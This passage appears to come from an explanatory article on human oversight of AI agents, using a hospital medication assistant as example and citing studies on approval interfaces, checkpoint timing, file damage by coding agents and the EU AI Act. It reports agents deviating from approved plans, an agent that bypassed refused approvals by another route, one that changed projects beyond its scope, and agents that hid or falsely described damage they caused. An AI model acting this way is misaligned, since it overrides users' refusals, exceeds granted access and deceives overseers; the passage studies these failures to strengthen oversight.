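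The researchers showed 80 volunteers such requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays, and together they made 960 decisions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Description with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
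| Details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect is uncertain: the adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays.

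A reviewer who is asked "Give 15 mg today?" on the second morning therefore also needs to know that the patient had 15 mg of methotrexate yesterday and that her doctor prescribed it once a week. But the hospital's software has to connect those two facts before it can warn the reviewer. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 89% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

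Coding agents have the same problem when they ask permission to run a command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. They point out that permission prompts show the command but not its effects. For example, a routine build command could run a malicious component that reads the user's private keys, and a user who read the command carefully before approving it would be no safer than one who glanced at it.

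Reviewing an agent's plan takes one decision instead of many, and it can reveal that five individually harmless orders add up to an overdose. But agents don't always follow the plans they declare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A program should therefore compare each order with the approved plan and ask for approval again if they differ.

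Approvals and refusals also need clear limits. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking for approval and continued by a different route. If a pharmacist rejects a daily order for methotrexate, the system needs to record whether the rejection applies only to that order or to any schedule that gives the drug more than once a week.

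Checking an agent's work partway through a task limits how much work an error can spoil. If the agent makes a mistake at step 3 of 20, a check after step 5 means redoing three steps, while a check at the end could mean redoing eighteen. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the total time a task takes, including the time people need to confirm the work, find and correct errors, and redo the steps that followed.

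When 48 people tried it, tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred the intermediate checks. But the model minimises time rather than harm, so the hospital would also need a check before any action that staff couldn't undo, even if the schedule put the next check later.

**The finished result.** Reviewing finished work doesn't interrupt anyone, and it comes when confidence scores are most informative. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52% said they checked the result once the agent had finished, but 63% sometimes doubted whether agents had done what they claimed. The reports that Zhong and colleagues studied support this doubt. Of the agents whose reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account of what had happened.

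A final check may also come too late. In 40% of the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover the files, the loss was permanent. People chose to report these cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents cause damage.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Holding changes back can't undo a leak, so the system still prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files. The draft orders suggested earlier would protect the hospital in the same way.

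### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and intervene in, override, reverse or disregard what it does. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

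Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk AI systems were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital should check which date now applies to its system.

This list of abilities doesn't specify the unit of review, so it doesn't by itself require a person to approve every order. But a pharmacist who sees an order only after a nurse has given the injection can't reverse it. Mitchell and colleagues also object that such rules rarely consider whether a person could realistically exercise all these abilities at each decision.

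### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears people down. An agent produces reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them, so people fall back on shortcuts. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and knowledge of the situation they would need to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Developers may also train new models on people's approvals, in which case careless approvals could teach agents the wrong behaviour.

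In the hospital, a pharmacist who has approved the assistant's orders for a year without writing any might no longer notice that a daily dose of methotrexate is strange. Much of the evidence for this loss of skill comes from other kinds of automation and from chatbots, and some of it is preliminary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend strengthening human review by using interfaces that make people stop and think at important moments, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and making sure they keep practising the work.

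One reply is that people still oversee agents, but differently. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents set limits before the agent starts, and 69% follow its work and interrupt or redirect it when necessary. Most pay closer attention when a task is important or risky. A person who restricts an agent to one folder and then reads the final changes may have more control than one who clicks "approve" two hundred times.

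The same survey weakens this reply because it shows that some people move to lighter oversight when they are tired or short of time, not because they have found a better method. In the survey, 42% sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, and 40% let agents run with little monitoring. One interviewee described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. The survey can't show whether any of these habits catch errors.

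The hospital could test this by planting known errors among the draft orders that pharmacists review and having a program remove any they miss before the orders reach the ward. If pharmacists catch 19 of 20 planted errors in January but only 12 of 20 in June, their oversight has weakened, even if every order still carries a pharmacist's approval.
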